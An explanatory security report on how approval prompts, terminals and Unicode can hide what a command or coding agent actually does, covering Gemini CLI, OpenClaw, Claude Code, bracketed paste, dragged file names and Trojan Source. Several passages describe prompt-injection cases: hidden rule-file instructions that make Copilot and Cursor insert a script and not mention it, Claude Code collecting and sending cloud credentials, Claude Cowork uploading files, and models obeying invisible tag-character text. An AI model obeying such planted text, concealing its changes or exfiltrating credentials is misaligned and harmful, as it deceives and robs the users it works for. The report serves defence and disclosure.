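Gemini CLI showed an accurate prompt for the search but never asked the user to approve the malicious command. The display fault only hid the evidence afterwards, so fixing it alone would have let the user discover the theft too late to stop it. Fixing only the comparison would have triggered a prompt for the second command, but the prompt would have been of little use if it had left out the same part of the line.

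| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Google releases Gemini CLI |
| June 27 | Tracebit reports the flaw, and Google rates it P2/S4 |
| July 23 | Google raises the rating to P1/S1 and escalates it to the product team |
| July 25 | Google releases the fix in version 0.1.14 |
| July 28 | Tracebit publishes its account |

P stands for priority and S for severity, and lower numbers are more serious. The report kept its first rating for 26 days, and the fix came two days after Google raised the rating, so the delay was probably due more to the rating than to the difficulty of the repair. Several other people independently found the comparison fault during that month.

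When Tracebit repeated the attack after the fix, the malicious command was clearly visible and Gemini CLI asked the user to approve the additional programs. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports that Gemini CLI now asks about every command in a line, even if the user has already allowed the first.

Tracebit also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude in July 2025 and found that neither appeared vulnerable. Both analysed commands more thoroughly before checking them against the approved commands, and their models seemed more resistant to the injected text. That result is well over a year old and covers only this attack. Three months before that investigation, Claude Code had shown users tool output with hidden text.

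### OpenClaw: a tool title that could rewrite the question

OpenClaw can ask the user to approve a tool call in a terminal, through a client for a protocol called ACP. Each request has a title that describes the call, and the title may come from an untrusted source. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-35651, reports that control sequences in a title could reach the approval prompt and change what the terminal displayed while the user was deciding.

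The same titles went into the permission logs, so someone who later checked the log in a terminal to see what they had allowed could be misled again.

According to OSV's copy of the GitHub advisory, OpenClaw's developers fixed the problem by sanitizing the title at its source and extending the filter from some CSI sequences to all of them. The prompt and the log now both receive the clean title, as will any screen that developers add later.

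The affected versions run from 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, but public records differ on which version first contained the fix. VulnCheck and the text of the GitHub advisory give 2026.3.25, while the advisory's version range gives 2026.3.28. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) has an automatically extracted value of 2026.3.24, although the same page lists that version as affected.

Most likely, the advisory was written before the fix was released, and the version number in it was a guess at the next release. The newest published version at that point was 2026.3.24. The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.3.28 don't mention the fix, so they don't resolve the discrepancy. Users can safely treat 2026.3.28 as the minimum version because no record lists it as affected. The discrepancy matters more for automated scanners, because a scanner that relied on OSV's extracted value would mark a vulnerable copy as safe.

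### Why the scores differ from an earlier OpenClaw flaw

CVE-2026-35651 is rated medium severity under both CVSS 4.0 (5.3 out of 10) and CVSS 3.1 (4.3). The scores are based on an easy attack over the network that needs no account and has a small effect on the integrity of information, with none on confidentiality or availability. When CISA assessed the flaw on April 14, it recorded no exploitation and a "partial" technical impact.

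OpenClaw had fixed another misleading prompt weeks earlier, in version 2026.3.11. Some commands use one program, a wrapper, to start another. OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) explains that the approval prompt could show only the inner command, while OpenClaw ran the wrapper as well. If an attacker had replaced the wrapper with their own program, that program ran when the user approved the harmless-looking command. As with Gemini CLI, the attack needed no control characters.

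OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) scores the wrapper flaw 7.3 (high), even though it was harder to exploit, because the score includes everything the attacker's program could do after the user approved it. The 5.3 score for the tool titles counts only the altered text. But an altered prompt is dangerous because of the action it gets a person to approve, so 5.3 seems too low if the tool can run commands or change important files, and about right if it can only look up the weather.

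Two further flaws could prevent OpenClaw from asking the user for approval. Before version 2026.2.23, the ACP client automatically approved some calls because their own metadata described them as read-only (OSV's *CVE-2026-32898* (2026)). Before version 2026.3.22, a tool could avoid the prompt for dangerous tools by presenting a false identity (OSV's *CVE-2026-35655* (2026)). In both cases, OpenClaw let an untrusted source influence whether the user could review its request.

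Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project's folder, but it used to read the project's settings before they answered, and those settings could define a hook that ran at startup. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now delays reading and running such settings until the user has decided.

| Case | What the user saw | What failed |
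|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, comparison | A request to run a search | The approval also covered an unrelated command |
| Gemini CLI, display | The beginning of a longer command | The screen left out the rest |
| OpenClaw, wrapper | The inner command | OpenClaw ran more than it had displayed |
| OpenClaw, tool titles | A prompt that the title could alter | The terminal acted on part of the text |
| OpenClaw, false metadata or identity | No prompt | OpenClaw believed what the tool call said about itself |
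| Claude Code, project settings | A question about trusting the folder | A hook could run before the answer |

Sanitizing control characters would have prevented only the tool-title flaw. The other flaws were in the agent's rules for choosing what to ask, show and run.

### What it takes to show the exact command

MITRE's category for this wider problem is *CWE-451*, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information. Its examples include "visual truncation", a fair description of what happened in Gemini CLI.

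*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed a rule against truncation three days before Google released its fix. The rule, now final, applies to programs that can install an MCP server on the user's computer with one click. They must show the exact command "without truncation", including all its arguments, and wait for explicit approval. The rule covers only installation, not the prompts an agent later shows before using a tool.

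Taken literally, it would also allow the OpenClaw flaw. A program could send the complete command to the terminal, including its control characters, and the terminal would hide part of it. A prompt has to show each control character in a visible form, such as `^[` for escape. Deleting the characters from the prompt is risky because the user approves one text and the agent runs another. If a command contains control characters without a legitimate need, the agent can refuse to run it.

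Approval prompts should also make long blank gaps visible, for example by replacing each gap with a note of its length. The agent should still run the original command, because spaces inside quotation marks can matter. Claude Code's October 2026 rule that the whole of a blocked call must be readable before the user can approve it would also help.

Even an accurate approval prompt can go out of date before the agent runs the command. If someone edits a script after the user approves running it, the same command has a different effect. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a defence for commands that OpenClaw runs on another of the user's machines. Each approval applies to one exact command in one folder, and OpenClaw rejects the request if either changes. When the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to identify the file and refuses to run it if it has changed since the approval.

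The documentation describes this as "best-effort", because a script can load other files that OpenClaw doesn't track. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, it does not treat the run as approved. This will sometimes block a harmless command, but otherwise OpenClaw would ask people to approve a command when it can't identify the file involved.

Delimarsky lists some risks that remain even when a program follows the installation rule. Users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, and a skilled attacker may write one that looks legitimate. Users may also not read or understand a prompt, even when it is accurate.

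### What a sandbox covers after a prompt misleads someone

Google's reply to Tracebit focused on sandboxing, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Its security team wrote that Gemini CLI's security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing", and that users without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. Tracebit's demonstration did run without a sandbox, with the warning on the screen. But running without a sandbox was the default, and the warning did not indicate that part of a command might be missing from the display.

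Google was right that a sandbox can help when a prompt fails. A good one limits what a command can do, no matter why it ran. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic making the same point about credentials: if they never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model.

In one of Anthropic's own tests, a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. InfoQ reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The test used no doctored prompt, since the employee was deceived before the agent was involved. A more accurate display would therefore have made little difference, but limiting file or network access could have stopped the theft.

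InfoQ also reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves prompts that often is unlikely to check the next one for signs of tampering. Anthropic's sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

The protection a sandbox gives depends on its settings. The table compares the default macOS profile in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* with the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which covers Claude Code.

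| | Gemini CLI, default macOS profile | Claude Code's command sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Only in the project folder | Only in the working folder |
| Reading files | Broadly allowed | Most of the computer |
| Network | Allowed | Approved domains only |
| If a command needs more access | Gemini CLI asks the user | Claude Code asks the user |

Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile would probably not have prevented the theft in Tracebit's demonstration, because the attack only needed to read some settings and use the network. Google offers stricter profiles and full containers, and advises using the most restrictive option that allows the work. Claude Code's defaults would have stopped the transfer or at least asked the user about an unfamiliar domain. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an attacker who has one can often use it to get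 the other.

The last row is the weak point because both sandboxes can grant more access if the user agrees. If an attacker can alter the request for access or push part of it out of view, the user may open the sandbox without realising it. OpenClaw's command approvals exist to let a sandboxed agent run commands on the real machine. The sandbox's protection therefore depends partly on an accurate prompt. Claude Code has a setting that prevents commands from being retried outside the sandbox, which takes the decision away from the user but breaks some tools.

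A sandbox may also cover less than its user thinks. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't apply to its built-in tools for reading and editing files, and Anthropic recommends sandboxing the whole program to include MCP servers and hooks. This matters for a flaw like OpenClaw's, in which the misleading text described a tool call that might not be a shell command. But stricter isolation takes work to maintain, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs configuring.

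An agent can do some damage without leaving the sandbox. A coding agent has to be able to change the project, so a command that the user approved by mistake can put a backdoor in the source code. Data can also leave through an approved network address. In one case, a malicious file caused Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to upload the user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the approved list. Anthropic then required requests to use the credentials issued for that session, which tied them to the user's account as well as the approved domain.

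Like Auto-GPT's container, a sandbox around the agent's commands does not protect the user's terminal, so an escape sequence can still alter the next approval prompt.

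## Bracketed paste and dragged files: data that arrives as typing

Users can also put a stranger's text into a shell's input by pasting it or by dragging a file into the terminal window. The terminal emulator then writes the text, or the file's path, to the PTY just as it writes keystrokes. This involves no echoback, because the terminal isn't answering a query. No program has to print the text first, so filtering the output of Git or an agent would not help.

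### How the terminal marks a paste

Suppose someone copies two commands from a web page, one that changes to a project's folder and one that lists its files, and pastes them at a shell prompt. Terminal emulators generally send a pasted line break as a carriage return, as if the user had pressed Enter, so the shell runs the first command before the user has time to read it.

Bracketed paste prevents this by letting the shell distinguish pasted text from typing. cirw.in's *bracketed paste mode* describes the exchange, which works like this at a shell prompt:

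1. The shell prints an escape sequence that turns the mode on in the terminal emulator.
2. When the user pastes, the emulator sends a start marker, the pasted text and an end marker. Both markers are CSI sequences, and the start marker contains the number 200.
3. The shell's line editor places everything between the markers on the command line, line breaks included, without running any of it.
4. The user reads the text and either presses Enter or deletes it.
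5. The shell turns the mode off before running a command, because the next program may not understand the markers.

With bracketed paste mode on, both lines in the example would wait at the prompt. But the emulator adds markers only if the program has requested them, so the mode doesn't protect a shell that doesn't use it.

### From indentation to safety

According to Dickey (2022), who maintains xterm, Ilya Zakharevich contributed the first version of bracketed paste mode in 2002, as one of several features for editing a command line with the mouse. Dickey left it out of xterm's normal builds because he was dissatisfied with the documentation. In March 2005 Joseph Allen, who wrote the text editor JOE, asked for much the same feature. JOE automatically indented each new line, so pasted code that was already indented came out indented twice. If the terminal marked the paste, JOE could turn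 off automatic indentation until the paste ended.

Neither request mentioned security. The mode became a safety measure later, as people got used to copying commands from web pages straight into a shell. Conrad Irwin, who wrote the cirw.in page in 2013, used the mode "to protect me from myself" because he often pasted the wrong thing. Bash's developers added support to a test version in November 2014, and Zsh's developers followed in June 2015. A current reference, terminfo-dev's *Bracketed paste (DECSET 2004)*, calls the mode a security feature.

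Dickey describes bracketed paste as "nothing more than a clue" that some input comes from a paste. Beaupré (2018), in *A look at terminal emulators, part 1*, wrote that the mode was "explicitly designed to neutralize this attack", meaning commands hidden in copied text, but the history doesn't support that. This matters because a marker meant only to prevent double indentation doesn't have to withstand forgery.

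### A forged end marker

Bracketed paste is another case of in-band signalling, because the end marker travels in the same stream as the pasted text. If the text contains its own end marker, the line editor treats everything after it as typing, and a line break there runs a command. The line editor can't detect the forgery, because the false marker is identical to the real one. The terminal emulator has the complete text before it adds the markers, so it can prevent the forgery by removing any escape characters first.

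The security researcher Jann Horn made a test page for this, listed on Horn's site as *Why copy-pasting from a website straight into your terminal is a bad idea*. The page displays a harmless command for downloading a project. When a visitor copies it, the browser also copies text placed outside the visible area. A second example on the page includes an end marker, to test whether the visitor's terminal filters it.

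In April 2013 another developer, Hayaki Saito, asked Dickey whether terminals should escape the end marker in pasted text. Dickey answered that bracketed paste was irrelevant and that people should not paste from an unfiltered source into a command interpreter. But he also thought xterm could refuse to paste most control characters, which would help more than changing the markers. Eleven days later, Dickey (2013) announced xterm patch #292, which did this by default but still allowed formatting characters such as carriage return.

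The VTE library got a similar filter in 2015. In *Filter out control chars when pasting*, Koblinger (2015) worried that pasted characters could interrupt a program or freeze the terminal. He also included the C1 controls, which VTE acted on in every text encoding. One user objected because he pasted coloured text into online bulletin boards and used pasted control characters to automate programs that had no scripting features. Koblinger did not want to add an option for so few people. In 2018 he added a note that the filter had also stopped pasted text from ending a bracketed paste early, a problem the original report had not mentioned.

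PuTTY adopted xterm's default in March 2018, and its developers described such filtering as already widespread. But Beaupré reviewed ten emulators that month and found that Konsole failed Horn's second test. A reader filed a bug report the next day (Pospisek, *security*, 2018), and a week later a Konsole developer committed a change that removes every escape character from a bracketed paste.

Removing only the end marker in a single pass is unsafe, because the remaining text can form a new marker. Kitty's code had this flaw until a contributor fixed it in June 2018. VTE's maintainers later stopped deleting control characters and now replace each one with a visible symbol. Persch (2021), in *[vte] terminal*, explained that "replacing something with nothing may be dangerous in itself".

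### Why neither protection works alone

Beaupré's article started an argument about whether the filters in xterm and VTE were enough. georg.s (2018) said they stopped pasted text from escaping a text editor or a bracketed paste. Beaupré replied that he had tested xterm and VTE, and that neither stopped Horn's attack unless the user had turned on bracketed paste in the shell, which was off by default in his tests.

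The paste filter and bracketed paste are two parts of the same protection. The filter has to let line breaks through because people often want to paste several lines, so only bracketed paste keeps a line break from running a command. Bracketed paste in turn depends on the filter to keep forged end markers out of the pasted text.

| Emulator removes escape characters | Shell uses bracketed paste | Pasted line break | Forged end marker, then a line break |
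|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Runs the line | Runs the line |
| No | Yes | Waits for Enter | Runs the line |
| Yes | No | Runs the line | Runs the line |
| Yes | Yes | Waits for Enter | Waits for Enter |

Only the setup in the last row is safe, and a user can lose that protection without noticing by logging in to a server whose shell is configured differently. The terminal's filter still works there, but the remote shell may not request bracketed paste mode.

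Beaupré preferred a plugin for the urxvt emulator that asked the user before pasting anything with a line break. A commenter soon pointed out that the plugin ignored another control character that can make bash run a line. When someone else responded by removing one more character from pasted text, the commenter warned that "enumerating badness usually doesn't end well" and gave further examples.

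### Characters that act before the shell reads them

The table leaves out a problem with Control-C that Zsh's developers discussed in 2015, before their shell supported bracketed paste. If pasted text contains a Control-C, the operating system acts on it inside the PTY, before the shell reads it. Chazelas (2015) explained on the Zsh mailing list that Linux then also discards any earlier input the shell hasn't read, which can include the start marker. If the marker is lost, the shell receives only the rest of the paste, with no start marker to show that it was pasted.

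A line editor can't fix this once a paste has arrived. Another participant wondered whether Zsh could turn off the special handling of Control-C only while inserting a paste. By Chazelas's account, that would be too late because the emulator writes the whole paste at once. Zsh would have to keep the handling off permanently at the prompt, and users would lose a convenient way to stop a slow operation in the shell itself. Alternatively, the emulator could filter out Control-C as well as the escape character.

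The same question came up in October 2023 on oss-security, a mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, during a discussion of how a web page could replace text a user was about to paste. One participant argued that terminals already dealt with this, because xterm protected bracketed paste by removing escape characters. Leadbeater (2023) disagreed. He found that implementations varied, and that with one combination of terminal and shell, a pasted Control-C still let a command run without further action by the user.

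He named two emulators that handled this well. Windows Terminal strips control characters other than whitespace, and asks before pasting line breaks if bracketed paste is off. Urxvt's plugin, which was criticised in 2018, now asks about any control character and offers to remove it. He also pointed out that hostile text can reach the clipboard without a browser, because some terminals let a program's output fill it. Rehberger later did this with a language model's reply.

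### The st debate of 2025

By 2025 the developers of most popular emulators had settled on filtering, but some people disliked bracketed paste itself. In May, Mass (2025), in *[dev] [st] Hardening bracketed paste mode* proposed that st, a deliberately minimal emulator, refuse to paste text containing the end marker. Suggestions in the replies ranged from filtering more than he had proposed to turning bracketed paste off.

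fomha4 (2025) thought the mode was bad design when programs turned it on by default. The terminal has to keep track of whether the mode is on, and if a remote connection breaks, nothing turns it off. The user's next paste then arrives with stray markers around it. fomha4 had disabled the mode in bash on machines with somewhere between hundreds and thousands of users, and not one of them had asked for it back. That shows the users could do without it, but not that they were safe, since someone who has never pasted a hostile command has no reason to complain.

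Lefèvre (2025) blamed the protocol for a different omission. He wrote that it should have included a way to encode an escape character within a paste, so that a terminal could pass on the complete text without risk of confusion. In a later message he added that the program that started the remote connection should restore the terminal's state when the connection ends, as it already has to do for colours and character sets. He also noticed that which characters xterm filtered depended partly on the current terminal settings, which a shell can change.

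The operating system can act on a pasted Control-C before the program receives it. Lefèvre's view that terminals should filter such characters, whether or not bracketed paste is on, therefore fits the evidence better than Nurpmeso's (2025) proposal to block only the end marker and the null character. Nurpmeso argued that mature programs already display other control characters safely, but they can do so only if they receive them.

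In November, Vargas Caballero (2025), in *[dev] [PATCH] Disable bracked paste in reset*, proposed that resetting st should also turn off bracketed paste, because of the nuisance that fomha4 described. The mode was still spreading. Three days after Mass's first message, Pitre (2025), in *[PATCH 1/2] vt*, proposed adding it to the Linux console, the text screen that works without a graphical desktop.

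### File names that type

When a user drags a file into a terminal window, many emulators insert the file's path at the cursor. macOS and Linux allow control characters in file names. If the emulator inserts the path unchanged, the line editor acts on those characters as if the user had pressed the corresponding keys. It might abandon the current line, start a new one and run part of the file name as a command.

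PortSwigger's *Drag and Pwnd* (2025) reported this in VS Code's built-in terminal. The researcher, Zakhar Fedotkin, reproduced it on macOS and Ubuntu. Windows was much less exposed, because its file system forbids control characters in names and VS Code uses a different shell there by default. The standard macOS terminal displayed a warning about files with control characters in their names, and Ubuntu's escaped the characters automatically.

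Fedotkin found the dragged-file problem while following up a related case. VS Code lets a project store arguments for a program, and it typed those arguments into a shell. In bash's line editor, one control character moves the cursor to the start of the line, so a project could include that character in the arguments to insert text before the intended command and change which program ran.

PortSwigger also printed an escaping function that looks safe but does not handle control characters. It puts a backslash only before characters that have a special meaning in shell commands, such as quotation marks and dollar signs. Quoting the control characters would not have been enough, because the shell's parser interprets backslashes and quotation marks only after the line is submitted. By then, the line editor has already acted on the control characters by moving the cursor or submitting the line.

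Microsoft did not consider the report a security issue. According to PortSwigger, Microsoft cited existing protections, such as VS Code's warning about untrusted projects, and the amount of user interaction an attack required. This is a fair answer for the stored arguments, which come with a project, and PortSwigger itself called that case unusual. It is less convincing for the dragged file, because someone can drag a file from a downloads folder without opening an unfamiliar project, and dragging a file doesn't normally mean agreeing to run it.

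### Tabby's two fixes

Other developers treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability. MITRE's *Ghostty affected by arbitrary command execution via control characters in paste* (2026) records that Ghostty let characters such as Control-C through in both pasted and dropped text. Ghostty's developers fixed this in version 1.3.0. The entry, which appeared in March 2026, notes that most graphical programs don't display the dangerous characters, so users are unlikely to spot them.

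The security firm Netsecurity built on PortSwigger's research and found the problem in the emulators Tabby, kitty and xfce4-terminal as well, whose maintainers have all fixed it. In a realistic attack that Netsecurity described, someone downloads an archive or clones a project, notices a text file, and drags it into the terminal to read it. A careful user might notice a command in the file's name, but file managers cut off long names, so an attacker can push the suspicious part out of view. Gemini CLI similarly hid the end of a long command from its users.

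Only the Tabby flaw, CVE-2026-45038, received a CVE from this work. GitHub assigned it, but MITRE had not responded to Netsecurity's requests for the other two, so a search of the CVE list for this problem will miss some of the affected programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-45038* (2026) rates the Tabby flaw 8.4 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for Ghostty's. The scores use different versions of CVSS and, as with kubectl and mmctl, assume different amounts of damage.

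Tabby's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.233 by handling control characters in dropped paths, and the advisory came out on May 15, 2026. Less than seven hours later, GitHub reserved a CVE number for a second flaw. MITRE's *Tabby* (2026) explains that the fix did not handle the punctuation that makes a shell run one command and insert its output into another. A hostile file name could still run code, but now only if the user pressed Enter. Version 1.0.234 fixed the second flaw.

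The first Tabby fix handled the control characters but not the punctuation, the reverse of PortSwigger's example. Text that arrives as typing passes through three stages, and each acts on different characters.

| Stage | What it can act on | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, inside the PTY | Control-C and similar characters | The emulator removes or replaces them |
| Line editor | Cursor keys, Enter, the paste markers | The emulator filters control characters, and the shell uses bracketed paste |
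| Shell parser, after Enter | Quotation marks, command substitution | The emulator quotes the path correctly for that shell |

For pasted text, the user decides whether the shell should interpret the punctuation in the last row, since the text may be a command that needs it. A dropped path is always a name, so the terminal emulator can neutralize every special character in it.

### Agents at either end of the PTY

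Dragging files into a terminal used to be a little-known convenience, but Netsecurity reports that more people have noticed it as Claude Code has become popular, because users can drag in files for Claude to process. While the agent is running, the file's path goes to the agent's input box, and the effect of any control character in the path depends on how the agent's editor handles it. The published demonstrations ran commands in ordinary shells, so they don't show that dropping a file into Claude Code would have the same result. But once the agent exits, dragging a file into the same window puts its path on the shell's command line.

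As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public advisory about how a coding agent's input box handles pasted text. That is weak evidence of safety, since researchers were still finding the file-drop flaw in well-known terminal emulators that year. Bracketed paste is useful in an agent much as it is in a shell, to keep line breaks in a pasted error log from submitting the message halfway through. But it does nothing against prompt injection, because the model reads the whole paste once the user submits it.

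An agent that controls a PTY and enters commands there does the terminal emulator's job, which includes sending the paste markers correctly. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sent them incorrectly in version 0.45.11, according to a user's report on its forum titled *Run_terminal_cmd tool adds incorrect bracketed paste markers #2728*. The user was running Git Bash on Windows 10. When the agent tried to run `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, part of the start marker was attached to the front of the name, so Bash looked for a program with that longer name and didn't find one.

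This was a malfunction, not an attack. The user's report attributes the markers to Cursor's own tool and mentions no hostile text, and the command failed to run. The report doesn't identify the cause, but Cursor most likely sent the markers when the shell had not turned on bracketed paste mode or had stopped processing them. Either would produce the same stray characters that st's users complained about after a lost connection.

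To avoid this, an agent has to track whether the program in its PTY has requested bracketed paste, and send plain text if it hasn't. If the agent does use the markers, it also has to filter the text between them, as a terminal emulator normally would, because the shell can't tell a forged marker from a real one.

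## Trojan Source and invisible Unicode text

Text can still be misleading after a program removes every escape sequence. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to almost every written character, includes characters that change the displayed order of letters, characters that are invisible, and letters from different alphabets that look identical. None of these uses the escape character or a C1 control, so a filter that looks only for terminal instructions lets them through.

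### Displayed order and stored order

Computers store text in the order people read it. English runs from left to right, while Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. When a line mixes the two, Unicode's bidirectional algorithm determines where each piece goes, mostly from the letters. The result is sometimes wrong, so Unicode has invisible characters, called bidirectional controls, that let a writer set the direction. One of them, the right-to-left override, forces the characters after it to run from right to left. If it comes before the letters abc, the reader sees cba, although the stored order is still a, b, c.

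Other bidirectional controls, called isolates, make a group of characters move as a block. A writer can make the characters in a line appear in almost any order by nesting isolates, but the effect stops at the end of the line.

*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, showed that bidirectional controls can make program code look different to a human reviewer from what actually runs. The reviewer reads the code in its displayed order, but a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run, uses the stored order. Most languages reject these controls among instructions but accept them in comments, which the compiler ignores, and in strings, which are pieces of quoted text. An attacker can therefore put the controls only in comments and strings, and arrange the line so that what the reviewer sees is also a valid program. The reviewer may see a security check that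 is really part of a comment and never runs, or see what looks like a comment but contains an instruction that does run.

The attack became public on November 1, 2021, but attackers had long used the same characters to disguise the file extensions of e-mail attachments.

### What the 2021 tests covered

Boucher and Anderson wrote demonstrations in twelve languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Each program looked as if it would print nothing, but it printed a message saying that the user was an administrator. Some of the techniques needed slightly odd-looking code. They ran the Bash example in Zsh, so the problem affects shell scripts as well as compiled programs.

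"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" also reports how editors and code-hosting sites displayed the attack in October 2021. VS Code, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all showed the misleading version of the code. Vim on macOS and Ubuntu showed the code point of each bidirectional control character instead of reordering the text.

GitHub searched more than a billion of that year's code changes for bidirectional controls left open in a comment or string. It found 7,444 changes, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Many probably came from developers' tools that inserted the characters carelessly. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and programs for disguising file extensions, but no clear Trojan Source attack on a real project. The Rust project searched its whole package collection and found no attacks either.

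Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen companies and organizations during the 99 days before publication, and nine committed to a patch. Some recipients dismissed the report quickly because it didn't resemble a familiar type of flaw.

| Tool | Response, as Boucher and Anderson recorded it |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error when it finds unescaped bidirectional controls |
| GCC, a C and C++ compiler | Warns about misuse by default |
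| LLVM, another compiler project | Put the check in a separate tool, to keep the compiler fast |
| Java | Left the problem to code editors |
| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and makes the characters visible |
| VS Code | Makes the characters visible by default |

The disagreement between the Java and Rust teams resembles the one over Git and the terminal. The better argument for a default compiler warning is that it protects people whatever editor they use. But it doesn't help someone deciding whether to approve a shell command, because no compiler processes the command before they decide.

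These results are out of date, and a scanner that still lists VS Code as vulnerable because of the 2021 test is wrong. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), also called Unicode Technical Standard 55 or UTS 55, reports that VS Code has laid out each comment, string and name separately since version 1.66, so text inside a comment can't rearrange the code around it. Microsoft's Visual Studio does the same.

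Approval prompts in a terminal don't automatically get this protection. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding-agent security, lists Trojan Source as a threat because an operator can approve a command other than the one displayed. Terminal emulators differ in whether they apply the bidirectional algorithm, so the same prompt may be accurate in one emulator and scrambled in another.

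### Look-alike letters, zero-width characters and tags

Three other groups of characters can mislead a reader without changing the order of the text.

Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. They include the zero-width space, which marks a possible line break, and the joiner and non-joiner, which control whether neighbouring characters connect. Tag characters include an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The letter e is number 65 in hexadecimal, and its tag counterpart is E0065. Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a text and later discouraged that use.

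A shell doesn't look at the shapes of characters at all, so it handles the groups in much the same way.

| Group | Harmless example | What a person sees | What a shell does with it in a command name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional controls | An override before abc | cba, if the display applies the algorithm | Looks for a name that includes the control |
| Look-alike letters | `cat` with a Cyrillic а | cat | Looks for a different command |
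| Zero-width characters | `cat` with a zero-width space in it | cat | Looks for a different command |
| Tag characters | `cat` followed by a tag letter | cat | Looks for a different command |

When a command name contains a lookalike or invisible character, the shell usually finds no such command and prints an error. It would run something only if somebody had already created a program or function with that exact name. Boucher and Anderson tested this with two functions whose names both looked like sayHello, one spelled with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н. Ten of the twelve languages they tested, including Bash, treated them as separate functions. Nearly all the compilers rejected invisible characters in function names, but Zsh accepted them in scripts.

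Look-alike letters are a bigger worry in arguments than in command names. If one is in a file name or web address, the shell runs the genuine command normally, but the command uses a different file or contacts a different server. Spammers were using look-alike web addresses by July 2000, when someone registered a copy of paypal.com with a capital I in place of the final l. Both letters are ASCII, so a rule that allows only English letters wouldn't have stopped it.

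The shell ignores all these characters in a comment and keeps them as data in a quoted string. It never converts tag characters back into ordinary letters, so a command written entirely in tags does nothing. The danger is that a language model may read the tags as words and then write an ordinary command.

### What models do with text that people cannot see

Tag characters are invisible on screen, but they still reach a model because its tokenizer processes text without rendering it. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have known since 2024 that several leading models read tags as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. The paper instead uses tags to mark a teacher's assignment so that an answer copied from a chatbot can be detected.

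How readily models obey such text depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models thirty trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. The instruction was written either in Unicode tag characters or in a code made of zero-width characters. Some versions hinted that hidden text was present or explained how to decode it. Graves ran the test with and without a tool for running Python code and collected 8,308 answers. The table shows how often a model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both types of hidden text and all levels of hint.

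| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The code tool was decisive because it let a model write a short program to decode the characters. Coding agents have such a tool almost by definition.

But the high figures also depend on the hints. Without a hint, each model followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time when it didn't have the tool, and between 0 and 11% of the time when it did. Graves put the hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives its model. An attacker who controls only a web page can't do that, though one who supplies tool descriptions is better placed to give the model a hint. The unhinted figures are therefore the fairer estimate for most attacks, but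 11% is still high for an agent that can run commands.

Anthropic's models responded more to tags and OpenAI's to zero-width characters. With hints and the code tool, Claude Opus 4 followed the tags every time, while GPT-5.2 almost never did. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or training data explain this but didn't examine either. Both companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates have probably changed. Because the companies' models responded differently, a test on one model isn't enough to conclude that a type of character is harmless.

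Rashidi studied the same mismatch in MCP tool descriptions, looking at what a person sees when approving a tool. The experiment tested eight ways of planting instructions in what a server tells an agent about its tools, and the results were the same in all three Python server libraries tested. All eight delivered the text intended for the model. Four got past a simple keyword filter, but of those, only the one that used Unicode tag characters was also invisible in the approval view.

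The tags vanished from the approval view because the experiment simulated that view by deleting invisible characters before showing the text. The experiment also didn't include a language model. It shows that the protocol carries the characters unchanged, but developers have to test whether their own agent's approval screen hides them.

### Rule files and GlassWorm

Coding assistants often read a rule file, which tells them how to write code for a particular project. Developers share these files with one another. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) reported that the security firm Pillar Security used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a rule file. The instructions told the assistant to add an outside script to its work and not to mention it. According to SC Media, when the researchers asked Copilot and Cursor to generate a web page, both added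 the script and neither mentioned it in its reply.

This demonstration covered two products in early 2025 and doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. As in Trail of Bits' test of Claude Code, hiding the text only got it past the human reviewer. To persuade the model, the text falsely claimed that company policy required the script. The added script was ordinary visible code, so a careful reader of the finished page could have found it.

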